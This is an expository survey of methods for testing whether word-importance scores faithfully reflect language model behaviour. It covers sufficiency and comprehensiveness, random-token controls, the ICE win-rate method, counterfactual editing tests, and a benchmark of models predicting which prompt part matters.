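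Asking people which words matter tests whether importance scores agree with human judgment, which researchers call plausibility. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that faithfulness concerns what the model does with an input, not what a person would do with it. Suppose a sentiment model has learned that reviews mentioning a certain director are usually positive. A faithful score would rank the director's name first, while most people would highlight "moving" or "brilliant".

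*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested three models, with two scoring methods each, on sentence pairs in which people had marked the words that justify the answer. The overlap between the top-ranked words and the marked words had almost no correlation with the results of a faithfulness test (between −0.02 and 0.03). With about 400 pairs per model, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so a weaker one may exist.

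### Keeping or removing the top words

DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two usual tests in 2020, as part of a benchmark called ERASER. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original answer, and $R$ the set of top-ranked words. Write $x^{R}$ for the text with only those words and $x^{\setminus R}$ for the text without them. Then

$$\mathrm{Sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \mathrm{Comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

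If the ranking is good, sufficiency is low and comprehensiveness is high. For example, the answer might have a probability of 0.9 with the full text, 0.8 with only the top words and 0.3 without them. Sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, and comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The names are easy to confuse. *Explanation Bias is a Product* swaps the two descriptions in its text, although its formulas are the usual ones.

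*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts changed predictions instead of measuring probabilities, and averages the results over different numbers of top words. A count is easy to interpret, but it doesn't reflect a drop in probability from 0.9 to 0.6 if the answer stays the same.

The two tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can also rank the same two explanations in opposite order, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. For example, in "Be brief. Keep it short.", each instruction is enough on its own but not necessary, so it does well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. In "Include recipes", each word is necessary but not enough on its own, so the results are reversed.

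Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a list of important words is incomplete without a definition of "important". Someone who wants to shorten a prompt needs to know which words are necessary, so comprehensiveness is the more relevant test.

A different kind of test checks the scores themselves and not just their order. It removes random sets of words $S$ and compares the actual change with the sum of the scores $\phi_k$:

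$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\Big(\sum_{k\in S}\phi_k-\big[s(x)-s(x^{\setminus S})\big]\Big)^2\Big].$$

This measure adapts one called infidelity to words. If each set contains one word, leave-one-out importance has an infidelity of zero, because each score is exactly the change caused by removing that word. For sets of two or more words, its infidelity can be large, for example when two instructions in the set overlap.

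A score can be faithful for some alterations and not for others. Madsen and colleagues' definition therefore requires a score to predict the effects of a stated family of alterations within a stated tolerance. They also require that the model's training covered such alterations. Leave-one-out importance meets the first condition for single deletions, but on a next-token model it usually fails the second.

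### Why a drop in the output proves little

Removing a large part of a text harms the output no matter which words are removed. A high comprehensiveness score therefore needs the same control as the experiments with function words, removing an equal number of random words in the same way.

Basu and Chakraborty measured how much this control matters across 120 combinations of model, task and test. They removed steps of a model's written reasoning rather than words, but the problem is the same. In one case, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the chosen steps had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 but did better than random steps only 19% of the time. The raw score and the comparison with random steps led to different verdicts in 53 of the 120 cases, and in 49 of those only the raw score was favourable. These counts depend on the cut-offs, which were 0.5 for the raw score and 55% for the comparison.

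A control that removes random tokens needs more than one random draw, because a single token can change accuracy greatly. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) ran each question 100 times, then 100 more times for each token removed. On one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" lowered accuracy from 100% to about zero. On another, where accuracy was low, removing any of several tokens raised it to nearly 100%. If the control happened to remove "hard", almost any ranking would look bad by comparison.

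Random words are a weak baseline, even with many draws. Many of them are function words, so a method that always picked nouns and adjectives, without ever running the model, would often do better than random. A stricter control would draw the random words from the same word class as the top words.

Removing text can also have too little effect on the output. Rezaee and colleagues tested their sentence scores by removing the selected sentences and generating the text again. Models could still write plausible text from memory, which limited what the test could show about any scoring method.

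### ICE

ICE, the method of Basu and Chakraborty, combines the random control with two ways of removing words. It is a sufficiency test and has these steps:

1. A scoring method ranks the tokens of a text, and the software keeps the top 20%.
2. The software either deletes the other tokens or replaces them with random tokens from other texts in the dataset, a procedure called retrieval infill. It skips replacement tokens on a list of words that would give away the answer.
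3. It computes how much of the original prediction is left.
4. It repeats the last two steps for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of these sets that the top tokens beat.

For step 3, let $s(\varnothing)$ be the model's score when it receives the instruction with no text, and $s(x_o^{r})$ its score when the software keeps the tokens $r$ and treats the rest with removal method $o$. The share left is

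$$\mathrm{NSR}=\frac{s(x_o^{r})-s(\varnothing)}{s(x)-s(\varnothing)}.$$

In one example, a model gives the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, compared with 0.50 for no text. The top-ranked words are "gorgeous" and "seductive".

| | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Text after removal | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Probability of positive | 0.72 | 0.61 |
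| Share of the prediction left | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

For deletion the share is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. Basu and Chakraborty call a win rate above 60% faithful, 55–60% weakly faithful, 50–55% near random and anything lower anti-faithful. (They label the 68% weakly faithful, which doesn't fit these limits.)

A 92% win rate on one text is weaker evidence than it seems. Four of the 50 random sets did at least as well as the top words, so the paper's formula gives a p-value of (1 + 4)/(50 + 1), or 0.098. The 50 draws also contain many repeats, because five words form only ten different pairs. The main experiments avoid this problem by averaging over 500 texts per dataset.

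Those experiments covered seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four tasks: the sentiment of short reviews, the sentiment of long reviews, whether one sentence follows from another, and the topic of news articles. One scoring method used the model's attention to each token, and the other used gradients.

For attention, switching the removal method moved the win rate across the 55% line in 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task:

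| Model and task | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, short reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B, short reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| LFM2 2.6B, news topics | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, long reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |

The 44-point gap for Llama 3.2 is exceptional. The median gap over all 28 combinations is about 3 points, and 24 of the gaps are below 10. The paper's confidence intervals for some win rates extend about 2 to 5 points in each direction, so chance could explain some of the smaller crossings, but the two Llama results are too large for that. Anyone who had used only deletion would have drawn a wrong, or at least different, conclusion about one of them and could not have detected the problem from the deletion results.

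On long reviews, infilling gave a higher win rate than deletion for four of the seven models, so it isn't always the stricter method. Basu and Chakraborty suspect that deleting 80% of a long review leaves the model with badly damaged text, while infilling keeps the normal length. They recommend reporting both methods and treating a gap between their results as uncertainty. Agreement is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because both methods discard 80% of the original text and may share a bias.

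With deletion, the top tokens did worse than random ones in 18 of 56 combinations, 14 with gradients and 4 with attention. Gradients often favoured a function word at the start of the text. For example, in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", "a" ranked highest with Llama 3.1 but beat none of the random sets. A raw sufficiency score wouldn't have shown that random tokens did better.

However, 16 of the 18 win rates were above 40%, and several were above 47%. A method that ranked tokens at random would fall below 50% about half the time, and would probably average slightly less than 50% because a tie doesn't count as a win. Most of these results are therefore better described as no better than random.

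Ties may also explain the results of a side experiment with GPT-2 on short reviews. Attention had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion but only 12.9% when a token for unknown words replaced the rest of the text. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the lower rate to degenerate output. If the model gives the same output for every masked text, the top tokens tie with the random ones and their win rate is zero, even if the model relies on them in normal text.

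The instruction around the text also affects the result, so a scoring method that passes with one instruction may fail with another. Across five wordings of the request to classify short reviews, the win rate of attention in GPT-2 ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%.

### Applying the control to leave-one-out importance

These experiments didn't test leave-one-out importance on language models that generate text, but the random control and the comparison of removal methods can be used with any score. For a prompt with a free-text answer, $s$ could be the log-probability of the original answer or a text score such as word count.

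Leave-one-out importance always passes the obvious test, which deletes the top-ranked word and compares the effect with that of deleting other single words. The test is circular because the top word is by definition the one whose deletion had the largest effect. It is informative only if it differs in some way from the original measurement, and the smallest useful change is to generate new answers. When 20 scores are noisy, the highest is usually partly luck, so a second measurement of it will tend to be lower.

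Testing with a different removal method is more demanding. Pham and colleagues found that deletion scores did best when the test deleted words, and *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically why this happens. The paper studies images, but its proof concerns linear models and so applies to the rent formula too. Suppose the test ranks columns by how much altering them lowers the predicted rent of flat D. Setting the size to zero lowers the rent by 700, while setting the distance to zero raises it by 200, so size should come first. If the test instead adds a random number between 0 and 1, altering the size raises the rent by 5 on average and altering the distance lowers it by 25, so distance should come first.

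Leave-one-out scores computed with zeros give the best possible order for the first test and the worst for the second, even though the model is the same. Picard and colleagues found that the ranking of more than 15 scoring methods for an image classifier also depended heavily on what replaced the removed pixels. Someone who has scored words by deleting them should therefore test the scores by replacing words, and vice versa.

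A short prompt limits what any such control can show. "Answer concisely and always suggest using Python" has seven words, so even if the top word beats all the others, the p-value is 1/7, or 0.14. Averaging over many prompts would help.

Leave-one-out importance can also fail ICE's test without being wrong, because its scores measure the effect of removing one word, while ICE uses texts with four fifths of the words missing.

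### Rewriting the top words

To avoid broken text, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, proposed a test in which the altered text stays fluent. A counterfactual here is a version of the text that leads the model to a different answer. A second model, the editor, writes it:

1. The software masks the top 10% of tokens according to the scoring method.
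2. The editor fills the gaps so that the text fits the model's second choice of answer.
3. If the model's answer changes, the test stops. Otherwise the software masks another 10%, up to a limit of 50%.

The result is the average share of tokens masked, and a lower share is better. If a ranking puts "gorgeous" and "seductive" first, the editor can replace them to write "a dull, witty, tedious movie", but if it puts "a" and "movie" first, the editor can do little to change the sentiment.

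Six scoring methods were tested on Gemma 2B, both after training it on each task and in a general version that follows instructions. One was a form of leave-one-out importance that sets a token's representation to zero. The table shows this method's results with the smallest of the three editors.

| Version of Gemma | Dataset | Leave-one-out | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the task | Short reviews | 35.5% | 44.6% |
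| Trained on the task | Long reviews | 32.7% | 43.8% |
| Trained on the task | News topics | 42.0% | 44.0% |
| General | Short reviews | 40.8% | 44.8% |
| General | Long reviews | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| General | News topics | 45.0% | 44.9% |

On reviews, leave-one-out was clearly better than a random order for the trained model, but only slightly better for the general model. On news topics, no scoring method consistently did better than random for the general model. This may be due as much to the test as to the scores. The average was about 45%, so roughly half of the texts or more must have reached the 50% limit, which leaves little room for differences between methods.

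Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also checked whether the altered texts were out-of-distribution, meaning that the model assigned them a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original sentences. With the general model and the leave-one-out ranking, 32.8% of the texts were out-of-distribution after deletion and 93.3% after masking, compared with between 1.3% and 10.9% of the texts that the editors wrote. For the trained model, every figure was below 2.5%, even after masking. They take this as a sign that the trained model handles damaged text better. But they also cite research showing that such training makes models worse at recognising unfamiliar text, so the check may not work for the trained model.

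The models are small and newer ones have replaced them, so the proposal is now mainly of historical interest, but better models would not remove its basic weakness. The test measures how easily an editor can change the answer by writing in certain places, and a capable editor might do it by inserting "not" almost anywhere. A word could then rank high because its position is convenient for such an edit. The test also needs a second answer choice, which a prompt such as "Write a respectful letter" doesn't have.

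### Asking the model to name the important part

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) take the effect of removal as the truth and test whether a model can predict it. Their benchmark has several tasks about a model's own behaviour. In the one closest to leave-one-out importance, another model divides a prompt into three parts. The software removes one part at a time and counts how often the final answer changes. The model under study then has to name the part whose removal changes its answer most often.

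In one example, Kalinda and her mother are working on a 360-piece jigsaw puzzle. Kalinda places four pieces a minute and her mother places half as many, and the question is how many hours they need to finish. The prompt also includes an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculated one. Claude Opus 4.7 did not follow that instruction and gave the correct answer, 1, in all five runs.

| Part removed | Answers in five runs | Answers changed |
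|---|---|---|
| Puzzle size and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% |
| Conversion to hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 100% |
| Request for a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

The right choice was the conversion to hours, but the model chose the request for a smaller number. Its stated reason was that this request would push the answer below 1.

The example also shows two weaknesses of counting changed answers. First, four of the five changes in the second row are only changes of unit, since 60 minutes is the same as one hour. Second, the puzzle can't be solved without the size and speeds, but the model usually guessed 1, which happened to be correct, so these facts had a low score even though the calculation needs them. Comparing the working as well as the final number would show that the model was guessing.

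Six frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.812 on average on this task. Ties can raise the score for random guessing above the 0.33 expected with three options. By default, the benchmark uses only one answer per version of the prompt. If no removal changes that answer, all three parts tie and any choice counts as correct. Random guessing would score 0.812 if about 72% of the prompts were ties of this kind.

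For this reason Zeng and colleagues also report skill, the improvement over always naming the most common option. On this task it was −0.026 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.030 for Qwen3 8B and 0.032 for GPT-OSS 20B. All three models did practically no better than that fixed answer, although frequent ties would also leave little room for improvement. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that models often deny the influence of words whose removal changes their output.

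Training GPT-OSS on the task raised its skill to 0.137. But training it instead to predict how often a feature would occur in its output raised its skill on this task to 0.138, so the gain may have little to do with knowing which part of the prompt matters. Some of the gain may come from formatting, since an unreadable answer counts as wrong.

The benchmark can't show whether leave-one-out importance is faithful, because the benchmark itself uses the effect of removal as the correct answer. Suppose it measures that effect by the change in reply length, and a prompt has three parts, "Be brief.", "Keep it short." and "Mention Python." Removing either of the first two doesn't change the length, because the other still keeps the reply short. The third would therefore count as the most important if removing it shortened the reply at all, and a model would get no credit for listing "Be brief."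 as the main reason its reply was short.
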